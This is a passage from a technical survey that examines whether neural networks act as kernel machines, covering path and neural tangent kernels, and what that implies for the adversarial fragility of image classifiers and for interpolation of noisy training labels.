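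Here ε is the learning rate and w_s(t) is the point a fraction t of the way along the step. The equation follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for steps of any size. Treating training points and queries as belonging to two separate copies of the input space, with a different gradient rule in each, makes the kernel symmetric. This also means the kernel's output need not be continuous.

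Combining all the steps into one kernel machine requires two more conditions. First, the untrained network must give the same output for every input, which setting its last layer to zero ensures. Second, the loss derivatives must stay constant during training. For classifiers, this holds if the log-softmax, the function that turns raw scores into log-probabilities, is counted as part of the network. The loss on a training point is then minus the output for its correct class, so the derivative is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others.

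This gives a kernel machine in the textbook sense, with coefficients that do not depend on the query. But the change during training is now in the kernel instead. Once the network is almost certain of a training point's class, the gradient of that class's log-probability is close to zero, so the point adds little more to the kernel. The trick does not work with squared error, and the network remains a sum of kernel machines.

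The formula was tested on three clusters of points in 100 dimensions, using a network with one hidden layer. With 100 sub-steps to approximate each integral, the kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. A second test used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a single sub-step, which corresponds to Domingos's version, the kernel's predictions did not match the network's well. A close match required a much finer approximation, and the finest tested had 200 sub-steps. So Domingos's approximation can have a considerable error at practical step sizes.

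Domingos left open whether his result extends to the optimisers people usually use. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) proves versions for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, and for its refinements momentum, RMSprop and Adam. Momentum adds past gradients to the formula, with older ones counting less, RMSprop changes how much each parameter counts in the similarity score, and Adam does both.

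These theorems describe the output averaged over the random choice of batches, so a single trained network may differ from that average. The error is of the order of the learning rate, or of its square root for Adam. The theorem for Adam also assumes that one of the optimiser's settings approaches 1 as the learning rate shrinks, whereas practitioners usually keep it fixed at about 0.9. The proofs require smooth networks, which excludes networks that use the common ReLU function, although Guo and colleagues use ReLU networks in several experiments.

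### Very wide networks: a kernel that stays fixed

In very wide networks, the coefficients stop depending on the query without any of these devices. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that as a network with suitably scaled parameters becomes wider, its tangent kernel approaches a fixed formula that holds throughout training. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training.

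The reason is that many small changes add up. Suppose a layer has N neurons and the network scales their summed output by 1/√N. To change the output by a fixed amount, each neuron's weights need to move by only about 1/√N. With enough neurons, no individual weight moves far enough to alter the gradients noticeably. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes how very wide networks can reach the lowest possible training loss while their parameters stay very close to their random starting values.

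With a fixed kernel and squared error, the equation for the outputs is linear and has an explicit solution. If training runs to the end and the kernel matrix K has an inverse, the result is

f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x) · K⁻¹(y − f_0(X))

Here k(x) lists the scores between the query and each training point, and f_0(X) lists the untrained network's outputs at the training points. The formula is kernel ridge regression as λ goes to zero, fitted to the untrained network's errors at those points. In this regime, the first step of Domingos's argument holds in full.

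A common choice of neuron is the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, give general formulas for a network with one hidden layer, from which the ReLU case follows. The hidden weights contribute the dot product of the two inputs times the probability that a random neuron is active on both. If θ is the angle between the inputs, this probability is (π − θ)/2π. The output weights contribute the average product of the neuron's two outputs. With standard Gaussian weights and no bias terms, the total is

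K(x, x') = (‖x‖ ‖x'‖ / 2π) · [sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ]

Divided by the two lengths, the score is 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0.47 at 60 degrees and 0.16 at right angles.

This kernel is not local. Doubling the length of a query doubles its score with every training point, so the network's output grows along any straight line from the origin. Two unrelated images of random noise, with values between 0 and 1, form an angle of about 41 degrees and have a score of 0.68 after dividing by their lengths. An attack of length 1.74, the largest allowed on a CIFAR-10 image, can lower such an image's score with its original by only about 1%. An attack on a network like this therefore has to exploit large coefficients of opposite sign that nearly cancel at the original image, because it cannot make the image dissimilar to all the training data.

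The kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth, so the limits that Donhauser and colleagues proved apply to it. But width alone does not put a network in the kernel regime, because even infinitely wide networks learn new features when their initial weights are scaled differently.

### How closely fixed kernels match real networks

Feature learning means that the network's internal representation, and with it the tangent kernel, changes during training. Domingos doubts that networks discover representations. In his view, gradient descent only selects features from a space that the architecture fixes in advance, namely the gradients of the network's function. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because those gradients depend on the parameters, which change during training. Researchers can study whether these changes improve predictions by comparing the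 trained network with its initial kernel.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain why the answer varies so much between tasks. In their model, the label depends on only d₀ of the d input directions, and the inputs vary r² times as much in those directions as in the others. The effective dimension is the larger of d₀ and d/r², which agrees with Donhauser and colleagues' definition up to a factor of about two. The number of training examples a kernel needs to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ is roughly the effective dimension raised to the power ℓ.

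The simulations use d = 1,024, d₀ = 16 and a target of degree 4. For these values, the formula gives about a trillion examples if the inputs vary equally in all directions, and about 65,000 if the relevant directions dominate strongly enough. The network's error was lower than the kernel's and depended much less on r. The corresponding theorem for networks shows only that good parameters exist, so the evidence that gradient descent finds them comes from the simulations.

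Photographs resemble the favourable case, because coarse patterns account for most of their variation and also reveal most of what the label depends on. One test of this added fine-grained noise to both training and test images. On greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cats, the network was only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than its fixed kernel without noise, but 4.5 points more accurate at the highest noise level reported. The gap also grew for a convolutional network on all ten classes when noise replaced the coarse patterns. Since the noise was also in the training data, these experiments measure how well each method learns, not how brittle it is.

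How the kernel compares with the network also depends on the amount of training data. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) defines the feature learning gap as the test error of the tangent-kernel predictor minus that of the network, at a given number of training examples. On two families of artificial targets, the kernel fell clearly behind after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two performed comparably up to about 10,000 examples, a fifth of the full training set. The gap can also be negative, meaning the network predicts worse than the kernel it started with.

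*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) questions whether the fixed-kernel limit should be called "lazy", since regression with this kernel can interpolate complex functions. But a model that fits its training data may still predict new data poorly. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) notes that infinitely wide kernels can do much worse than finite networks, and attributes this to the kernels' fixed features.

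The largest difference in these comparisons comes from *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026), in which a network predicts a critical temperature for materials. The network's error is 2.11 kelvin on one measure and 7.20 kelvin on another. Regression with the tangent kernel taken after training has errors of 2.24 and 7.61 kelvin, while regression with the kernel taken before training has errors of 21.7 and 31.9 kelvin. So for this network, almost all of the kernel's usefulness comes from training.

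The close match between the network and its trained kernel is weak evidence that the network works by comparing queries with training examples. Courtois and colleagues point out that if a network's last layer is linear, its gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the output of the layer before. The trained kernel's features therefore already contain everything needed to reproduce the network exactly, although regression on those features can still fail to find the right weights.

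Training does not always find useful features. Courtois and colleagues designed a network that can compute whether the number of ones up to each position in a 128-bit string is odd or even. With fewer than eight channels, it never learned to do this from a random start, although suitable parameters existed. It succeeded only when training started very close to those parameters. Bell and colleagues also suggest that the unusual properties of learned kernels may explain why networks fail at robust classification. If so, brittleness would come from the particular kernel that training produces, not from a weakness that all kernel estimators share in high dimensions.

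### Distance under a learned kernel

Because training shapes the kernel, pixel distance is the wrong measure of how far a query is from the training points. The distance that matters to a kernel machine is

√(K(x, x) + K(x', x') − 2K(x, x'))

This is the straight-line distance between the two inputs' feature vectors, which for a tangent kernel are the gradients.

Domingos's sine wave shows how much tangent-kernel distance can differ from ordinary distance. Suppose the model is A sin(ωx + φ), with parameters A, ω and φ. The gradient with respect to these parameters is (1, 0, 0) at every peak, so the tangent-kernel distance between any two peaks is zero, even if they are a thousand periods apart. At a peak and a nearby zero crossing, the dot product of the gradients is 0. A training example at one peak therefore affects the prediction at a distant peak more than the prediction a quarter of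 a period away. This depends on building the sine into the model, and a ReLU network would have a different kernel, but it shows that a kernel machine need not fail far from its training points.

Guo and colleagues observed similar effects when they trained a network to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points in a disc of radius about 0.9. The 100 training points nearest to a given point by ordinary distance came from both classes, but most of the 100 nearest by the tangent kernel after training had the point's own label. Courtois and colleagues ran a similar test with a disc of radius 0.5 and found that the nearest points by the kernel resembled those by ordinary distance. One explanation is that training reshapes the kernel mainly where the task requires it, and the wider gap between the classes made this less necessary.

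Guo and colleagues found that when the target was a square wave, points on either side of a jump could be close together on the line but far apart under the kernel. Adversarial examples would require equally abrupt changes where the target has no jump, since an attack does not change the correct label of a photograph. A kernel explanation therefore has to show why training would create jumps there.

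The 128-bit task directly tests whether a network has to fail away from its training points. With eight or more channels, the same design learned the task from random starting weights. Courtois and colleagues trained it on 10,000 strings containing ten ones each and tested it on 100,000 strings containing twenty. Every test string differed from every training string in at least ten positions, yet the error was about one in ten million. The task is a version of parity, on which a Gaussian kernel machine did worse than guessing. But the architecture was unusually well suited to the problem, and Courtois and colleagues found that a standard image network failed on unfamiliar shapes in a related task. Networks trained by gradient descent can therefore either succeed or fail away from their training points.

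A kernel machine can be either robust or fragile. Bell and colleagues note that their exact formula extends to adversarial training, with the altered images replacing the original training points. The formula can therefore describe a network with no robust accuracy as well as one with 73.71%. Being kernel machines cannot explain why the two networks differ, although a difference between their kernels might.

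One could save Domingos's argument by restating it to say that a network fails when a query is far from the training points under the network's own kernel. Guo and colleagues offer some support for this. They trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on ten printed images of each digit. The network tended to be more accurate on digits whose printed versions had higher tangent-kernel similarity to the training images. But the kernel comes from the same network whose errors it is supposed to explain, so this correlation does not show that low similarity causes the errors.

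The restated argument also depends on how many directions the gradients vary in. A gradient has as many coordinates as the network has parameters, often millions, but the gradients of different inputs may vary in far fewer directions. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, reports that a relatively small number of directions accounts for 95% of this variation on MNIST and CIFAR. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the same idea in a theory of ordinary test error, based on how far the features can be compressed after training. If the learned features vary in only a few directions, the curse of dimensionality is less likely to explain why a network fails.

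The most important evidence missing from the restated argument is a measurement of how far adversarial examples lie from the training points under the learned kernel, compared with ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Neither Bell and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report one. In the dissertation, Bell set out to explain adversarial examples, but describes the kernel work as a digression and leaves its application to adversarial attacks for later research.

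## Adversarial examples in kernel machines and in networks that behave like them

If networks are brittle because they are kernel machines, then kernel machines should be brittle in the same way. Researchers have tested this by attacking both kernel machines and networks in the kernel regime, where networks most closely match ordinary kernel machines.

### Attacks on a Gaussian model

Goodfellow and colleagues compared a Gaussian model with two others on MNIST. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the loss to move every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. They set ε to 0.25, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. Across a 28 × 28 image, this gives a change of Euclidean length 7. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because almost every pixel is either ink or blank.

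The Gaussian model was a radial basis function (RBF) network with no hidden layers. It gives a class the probability

p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)ᵀB(x − μ))

where μ is a center for the class and the matrix B sets how quickly the probability falls in each direction. This is a Gaussian kernel between the query and μ, so the model is a small kernel machine whose centers need not be training points. The other two models were a softmax classifier, which is linear, and a maxout network, which joins many linear pieces together. The last column of the table is for 10,000 images of pure noise, where giving any digit a probability above 50% counts as an error.

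| Model | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong | Error on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

On unaltered test digits, the RBF network's average confidence was 60.6%. The attack moves an image away from the correct center but not close to another, so every class gets a low probability. This is possible because each class has its own probability; if the ten had to sum to 100%, the highest could never fall below 10%. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples, but the immunity covers only confident errors. If the network has to name a digit, it still gets more than half of the altered images wrong.

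A local kernel machine should lose confidence far from its data. The maxout network instead gives wrong answers with 97.6% confidence and confidently assigns digits to nearly all the noise. Its mistakes also resemble a linear model's more than the RBF network's. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an image made to attack the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks both misclassified such an image, they chose the same wrong digit 54.3% of the time.

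RBF units respond only to inputs near their centers, so they generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but every model that could resist adversarial examples had a high error on its training data. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) compromises by using RBF units only in the last layer of a deep network and rejecting inputs when confidence is low. Relatively few adversarial examples transferred between these networks and ordinary convolutional ones.

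### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the linear models' failure with a short calculation, which Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, later corrected and extended. For a small change δ to the input, the loss changes by about δ · g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the best choice is to move every coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of g_j. The loss then rises by about

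ε Σ_j |g_j|

With random noise the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel. With an attack they all have the same sign.

Even in a single neuron, small input changes shift the output far more when they are chosen to do so than when they are random. Suppose the neuron has d inputs of typical size 1 and random weights with variance 1/d, the usual starting choice because it keeps signals the same size from layer to layer. Its output then has a typical size of 1. The average weight has a magnitude of about 0.8/√d, so the magnitudes sum to about 0.8√d, or 44 for d = 3,072. Changing every input by 0.03 in the worst direction shifts the output by about 0.03 × 44 ≈ 1.3, enough to reverse its sign in most cases, while the same changes with random signs shift it by about 0.03.

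Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the damage would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. They did not account for weights shrinking as d grows, which reduces the growth to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this rate for a broad class of ReLU networks at the start of training, including convolutional ones, and find that the network's design hardly affects it. In their experiments, the damage still depended on d after both ordinary and adversarial training, and the dependence disappeared only with a heavy penalty on large gradients.

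Dimension therefore matters here because the calculation sums d terms, not because of the curse of dimensionality, since the calculation doesn't involve training points or the density of the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that if the data were the cause, higher resolution should make photographs easier to classify, because neighbouring pixels contain mostly the same information.

One of their observations does fit Domingos's account. Gradients differed greatly in size between training and test images, which suggested to them that away from the training set, networks may return to the kind of gradients they had before training. If so, the training points have some protection that does not extend far from them. But even ordinary test images lie outside the protected region, and the network classifies those correctly.

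### Fragility before any training

A network can be fragile before it has any training points at all. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of k neurons and random weights:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_ℓ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x)

Each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 at random, each w_ℓ is a random vector of length about 1, and ψ is the neuron's response function, such as the ReLU. The sign of f gives the class. The inputs have length √d, so each coordinate is typically about 1 in size.

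The argument rests on three estimates. The output f(x) is of order 1, because the random signs make most of the sum cancel. The gradient of f with respect to the input also has length of order 1, whatever the dimension d. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. So f is nearly linear around x, and a single step of roughly constant length, against the gradient if f(x) is positive or along it if f(x) is negative, takes the output past zero.

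For an input of length √d, a step of length 1 is 1/√d of the input's length. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3072, so √d is about 55.4 and the step is about 1.8% of the input's length. An image of random noise with values between 0 and 1 has a length of about 32, and 1.8% of that is 0.58, a third of the 1.74 that the usual limit allows. The exact constant depends on the neuron and on how often the attack has to succeed. For ReLU neurons, the output's average size is about 0.56 and the gradient's length is about 0.71, so the average step is about 0.8, or 1.4% of the input's length.

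In experiments with 100 random networks and 100 random inputs for each, one step always reversed the sign when d and k were both above 50. As d or k grew, the smallest sufficient step stayed about constant. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but they had to be larger before the attack always succeeded. Bartlett and co-workers then proved the result for deeper random networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021).

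Bubeck and colleagues note that an attacker of a ReLU network could use the direction Σ_ℓ a_ℓ w_ℓ, which is the same for every input, instead of the gradient at x. Similarly, practical attacks can use one fixed pattern to make a network misclassify many different photographs.

### Trained networks that stay near their random start

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove that the result for random networks also holds after training, if training moves the weights only a little. Their network has m hidden ReLU neurons and inputs of norm 1. Each neuron's weight vector may move at most C₀/√m from its random starting point, which is the distance that theories of the kernel regime assume.

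Within that distance, training can change the output by at most the constant C₀. The initial weights are larger than in the previous model, so the gradient starts with length of order √d, and its length is still at least √d/4 after training. A step of length around 1/√d can therefore still reverse the sign. For any given input, this holds with high probability over the random initialization, for all permitted weights at once. At least 90% of queries can therefore be attacked successfully, whatever the data distribution.

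The theorem covers every permitted set of weights, so no training method, including adversarial training, can help as long as the weights stay in range. The input x can also be a training point, provided that it was chosen without looking at the random initial weights, so a query at distance zero from the training data is as vulnerable as any other. This is hard to reconcile with Domingos's explanation, since the comparison with kernel machines applies best to these networks.

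The theorem's conditions are far from practice, however. The width m must be at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant were 1, both conditions could hold only for inputs with more than about three million coordinates. The result for ReLU networks by Bubeck and colleagues has a similar upper limit on the width. For images of ordinary size, the evidence has to come from experiments.

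Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, using MNIST images resized to d pixels, with d between 25 and 784. All the networks had test errors below 1%. The smallest step that changed the answer shrank in proportion to 1/√d, as predicted. They then used adversarial training, pulling the weights back whenever the weights moved too far. They tested the resulting networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and returns the image to the permitted range after each one. In networks with 1,000 neurons, robust accuracy dropped sharply when the size of the perturbation reached about 5/√d of the image's length.

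At 784 pixels, 5/√d is 18%, ten times the 1.8% calculated above for a CIFAR-10 image. The constant in front of 1/√d evidently matters a great deal, and telling 0 from 1 is an unusually easy task. The effect of giving the weights more freedom is more informative. With attacks of 20% of the image's length, networks whose weights could move further than about 25/√m became completely robust to PGD, while the robust accuracy of those held closer to their initial weights quickly fell to zero. Both kinds had the same training images, so the distance between queries and training points cannot account for the difference.

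### Attacks computed from the kernel alone

The explicit formula for a network with a fixed kernel also gives the gradient of its output with respect to the input. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this to construct attacks without training a network. After training for a time t with squared error and learning rate η, an infinitely wide network predicts on average

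f_t(x) = k(x) · K⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt)) y

where k(x) and K hold the kernel scores, as before, and the labels in y are +1 or −1. The best single-step attack on a query with label y₀ is

x − y₀ ε sign(∇f_t(x))

Computing it takes the network's design and the training data, but not its weights.

They compared these attacks with attacks on real networks that had one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 neurons, using MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (cars against aeroplanes). Throughout training, the gradients from the kernel and from the network pointed in very similar directions. The kernel's attacks reduced the network's accuracy about as much as attacks that used the network's own weights, and in the end both brought robust accuracy on cars and aeroplanes down to 0% at 8/255. Networks with different random starts all had gradients close to the kernel's, which may help explain why adversarial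 examples carry over between networks of the same design.

These networks were deliberately made wide and trained slowly to keep them in the kernel regime, so the agreement is little evidence about an ordinary WideResNet. Within that regime, it comes close to directly showing that a kernel machine and the corresponding network have the same weaknesses.

Tsilivis and Kempe then looked for where in the kernel the weakness lies. The matrix K can be written as Σ_i λ_i v_i v_iᵀ, where the v_i are its eigenvectors, each a pattern of values across the training points, and the λ_i are its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the kernel expresses each pattern. At the end of training the prediction is then a sum of separate functions, which they call features:

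f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λ_i) (k(x) · v_i)(v_i · y)

They tested each feature as a classifier on its own, using its accuracy on unaltered images to measure usefulness and its accuracy under attack to measure robustness. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. The fourth seemed to represent an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues still predicted the label better than chance, but an attack could reduce their accuracy to almost nothing, and they looked random to human observers. The pattern was much the same for fully connected and convolutional kernels.

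The factor 1/λ_i suggests why. The norm of f⁽ⁱ⁾, as defined for kernel ridge regression, is |v_i · y|/√λ_i. A function's output can differ between two inputs by at most its norm times their distance under the kernel, so a feature with a small eigenvalue can be steep. If two features contribute equally to fitting the training labels but one has an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller, its norm and the limit on its steepness are both 100 times larger. The feature with the smaller eigenvalue has the large coefficients of opposite sign that can make ridge regression fragile.

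The kernel regime therefore reproduces the fragility of networks, because the fitted function is steep in some directions. The training points matter because they determine the eigenvectors and coefficients, but the distance from the query to the nearest training point has little to do with the fragility.

Eigenvalues also determine the order in which features are learned. By time t, training has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ηλ_i t) of feature i, so the robust features, which have larger eigenvalues, are learned before the fragile ones. This agrees with what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed in ordinary networks, where continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness.

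Tsilivis and Kempe tried to improve robustness by keeping the robust features and dropping the others. They added features one at a time, starting with the most robust. On images of cars and aeroplanes, this produced some robustness, and the best result came before all the features had been added. On the ten digits of MNIST, they could not get useful accuracy without losing the robustness. They concluded that the features of a conventional kernel are probably not enough, and that something like adversarial training has to supply better ones.

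### How adversarial training changes the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the tangent kernel of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 during ordinary training and during adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255. The kernel's pattern of similarities changed more under adversarial training than under ordinary training, but most of the change happened within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Under ordinary training, the similarity scores kept growing, and the kernel's overall size ended up orders of magnitude larger than under adversarial training. The 20 largest eigenvalues accounted for more of the adversarially trained kernel, so its predictions depended more on the directions that tend to be robust. Those top directions had also changed a lot, so adversarial training did more than reweight existing features.

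Freezing a kernel and reusing it in a new model makes it possible to separate the kernel's contribution from that of the rest of training. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) did this with ResNet-18, a common image network, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. They trained the network for some number of epochs, froze its tangent kernel and discarded its predictions. They then fitted a new model with that kernel, using only unaltered images, so any robustness in the new model had to come from the kernel.

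The new model had a robust accuracy of 55.5% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 4/255 when it used the kernel from 100 epochs of adversarial training, compared with 51.8% for the adversarially trained network itself. With the kernel from around the tenth epoch, the new model reached 62.1%. These figures are not comparable with the RobustBench leaderboard because the perturbation limit is half the usual one and the attack was PGD.

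The kernel from ordinary training was also partly robust. A new model fitted with it reached 41.4% robust accuracy, though with a spread of almost 10 points between runs, while the network that had produced the kernel had almost none. Loo and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a network's output accumulates over all of training. By about the thirtieth epoch the network has essentially fitted its data, so the later, more robust kernels add very little. Domingos's path kernel is a sum over the same history. If Loo and colleagues are right, a conventionally trained network is fragile largely because of what it learned while its kernel was still poor.

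The result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' theorem that no network in the lazy regime is robust, because the theorem is about networks near a random starting point. Here the kernel is also fixed during the second stage, but training has already shaped it. Loo and colleagues obtained 76.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 by adversarial training with a frozen kernel. A fixed kernel can therefore be robust, and networks in the lazy regime lack robustness because of the particular kernel that random weights give.

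It is less certain that the kernel settles early. Loo and colleagues found that it came close to its final form within 30 epochs under both kinds of training. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) argues that some earlier work looked only at the early stage and that the kernel can keep changing. It tracks the kernel over 200 epochs for three adversarial methods. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Fu and Wang showed in 2025 that robustness eventually declines if adversarial training goes on for too long.

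### Kernel machines that resist attacks better than networks

The results so far concern tangent kernels, which are not local. Recent evidence on local kernels points the other way. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked Gaussian and Laplacian kernel machines alongside conventionally trained networks. The kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly as the attacks grew, and in some ten-class tasks the gap in accuracy reached 40 percentage points.

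The most striking results are on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, where each pixel could change by up to 40/255. A Gaussian kernel machine trained with the logistic loss, which rewards a high probability for the right class, kept 73.4% accuracy, while two adversarially trained networks kept 28.0% and 20.1%. Adversarial training on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, used changes of only 8/255. If training on KMNIST used a similar size, the networks were tested on much larger changes than they were trained to resist.

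But Gaussian kernel ridge regression kept only 12.5% accuracy in the same test, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The two kernel machines use the same family of kernels and the same training points. They differ in the loss, the fitting procedure and possibly the bandwidth, and these differences changed the result more than the choice between a kernel machine and a network did. The robust kernel machine, however, was less accurate on unaltered images than nearly all the other models.

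The advantage shrinks on harder images. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to 4 points in four cases out of five. A small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel machines under L2 attacks and better under L∞ attacks. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the results may overstate how robust kernel machines are, because researchers developed these attacks for networks, but they think this unlikely. For most models, they found no sign of overstatement when they used a second attack that does not use gradients directly. However, the apparent robustness of one model, a random-feature approximation to the Laplacian kernel machine, fell substantially under that attack.

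Whether feature learning makes a kernel more robust seems to depend on how the learning works. The study included recursive feature machines, which repeatedly adjust a kernel to emphasise the input directions that most affect the model's own output. They were often more accurate than the original kernel machine but less robust, and with the Laplacian kernel, more rounds of adjustment reduced robustness further. In ResNet-18, by contrast, Loo and colleagues found that the kernel became more robust during training.

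Yadav and colleagues found that smaller bandwidths made kernel machines more robust. An explanation based on distance would not predict this, because a smaller bandwidth puts every query further from the training points relative to the bandwidth. With a Gaussian kernel, a smaller bandwidth σ magnifies an attack's effect on the ratio between two training points' scores. But it magnifies the nearer point's lead by the same factor, so σ does not affect which of the two scores higher after the attack.

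The coefficients depend on the bandwidth σ. In the earlier example with training points 0, 1 and 2 and labels 1, 3 and 2, exact fitting with σ = 1 gives coefficients of 0.02, 2.61 and 1.04. With σ = 10 they are about −3,762, 7,427 and −3,737. A wide Gaussian makes the three points look almost identical, so the model can reproduce their different labels only by subtracting very large numbers from each other. The kernel matrix then has a very small eigenvalue, which is also when Tsilivis and Kempe's features tended to be fragile. This probably explains part of the bandwidth result, and perhaps also why Yadav and colleagues found that smoother kernels, whose eigenvalues fall off faster, were less robust.

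## Fragility caused by fitting noisy training data exactly

Label noise can give neighbouring training points different labels even where the target hardly changes. Fitting those labels exactly can force a smooth kernel machine to use the very large coefficients that make it fragile. Large networks often fit every training label, including the noisy ones, and still predict new data well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Recent theorems show that such a fit can do almost no harm on ordinary inputs and still leave the model vulnerable to adversarial attack.

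### Adversarial risk

Most of these theorems concern regression, where the label is a number. Each label is y_i = f*(x_i) + ξ_i, where f* is the target and ξ_i is random noise with variance σ². The inputs are spread fairly evenly over the cube [0,1]^d. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, measure the robustness of a fitted function f by its adversarial risk:

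R_r(f) = E max_{‖x' − x‖ ≤ r} (f(x') − f*(x))²

The attacker may move the query x to any point x' within a distance r. The error is the difference between the prediction at x' and the target's value at the original x. The expectation averages the squared error over queries and training sets. When r = 0, this average is the ordinary expected squared error.

For targets of smoothness s, the best rate that any method can guarantee is

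r^(2 min(1,s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The second term is the ordinary minimax rate. The first is the error caused by the attack, and even someone who knew f* exactly would incur it, because f* itself can change between x and x'. If the slope of f* is bounded, a move of length r changes f* by at most a multiple of r, which gives a squared error of order r². A rougher target, with s below 1, can change by r^s. Smoothness beyond s = 1 does not reduce this term, because a very smooth function can still have a slope.

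Small attacks add almost no error by this standard. With s = 1, d = 1 and n = 1,000, the two terms are equal at r = 0.1, and the ordinary error is larger for any smaller r. Peng and Yang had already proved the rate for Hölder classes, which limit a function's derivatives at every point. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* proves it for Sobolev spaces, which limit the derivatives on average and correspond to the tangent kernels of ReLU networks.

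### What an exact fit adds

Peng and Yang then work out the best possible risk for an estimator that has to reproduce every training label. It has a third term, the average over queries x of

E max_{i: ‖x_i − x‖ ≤ r} ξ_i²

When a model fits noisy training data exactly, an attacker can cause a squared error as large as the largest squared noise value among the training points within reach. For example, if the target is zero everywhere, the label at training point x_i is just its noise ξ_i, and an exact fit must output ξ_i there. The attacker therefore moves the query onto the reachable training point whose noise is largest in magnitude. No method that fits the data exactly can avoid this, whatever the model does away from the training points.

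To show that an estimator can achieve this risk, Peng and Yang take a good estimator that does not fit the noise and change its values only at the training points. Its ordinary risk stays the same because a random query has probability zero of landing exactly on a training point, but an attacker can choose a query that does.

The third term depends on n r^d, which is the number of training points in the attacker's ball, up to a constant factor. If n r^d is far below 1, the term is about n r^d, because the attacker rarely has a training point to move to. Once n r^d reaches about 1, the risk no longer shrinks to zero as data accumulate. When n r^d exceeds a constant times log n, the term grows like log(n r^d), because the largest square among m Gaussian noise values grows like 2σ² log m. Since the target is bounded, a model that always predicted zero would eventually be more robust.

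Stopping slightly short of an exact fit does not help, because the same rates hold if every prediction at a training point is within a fixed multiple of σ of its label. To avoid the harm at any attack size, the model must be allowed to miss labels by a constant times √(log n), which is about the size of the largest noise value in the sample.

This mechanism is the reverse of the one Domingos proposed, because the attacker moves the query onto a training point, and the error is largest at zero distance. Dimension also has the opposite effect. For fixed n and r, adding dimensions spreads the training points out and leaves fewer within the attacker's reach, which Peng and Yang call a "blessing of dimensionality".

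### The curse of sample size

More data can make an exact fit less robust to attacks of a fixed size, because each new training point adds a noisy value that the attacker may be able to reach. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". They tested it with a single input variable between −2 and 2 and noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median adversarial risk over 100 runs for the target function x³ − x and 80 training points.

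| Estimator | Fit to the training labels | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no constraint | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, altered at training points | within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomial, altered at training points | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with singular kernel | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
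| Smallest-norm ReLU network | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three estimators differ only at the training points, so they have the same ordinary risk. The singular kernel becomes infinite at distance zero, so at each training point, that point's own label gets all the weight. Its ordinary risk is nearly as low as theirs, but a small attack raises it almost ninefold. The network did worst, although its results varied widely between runs.

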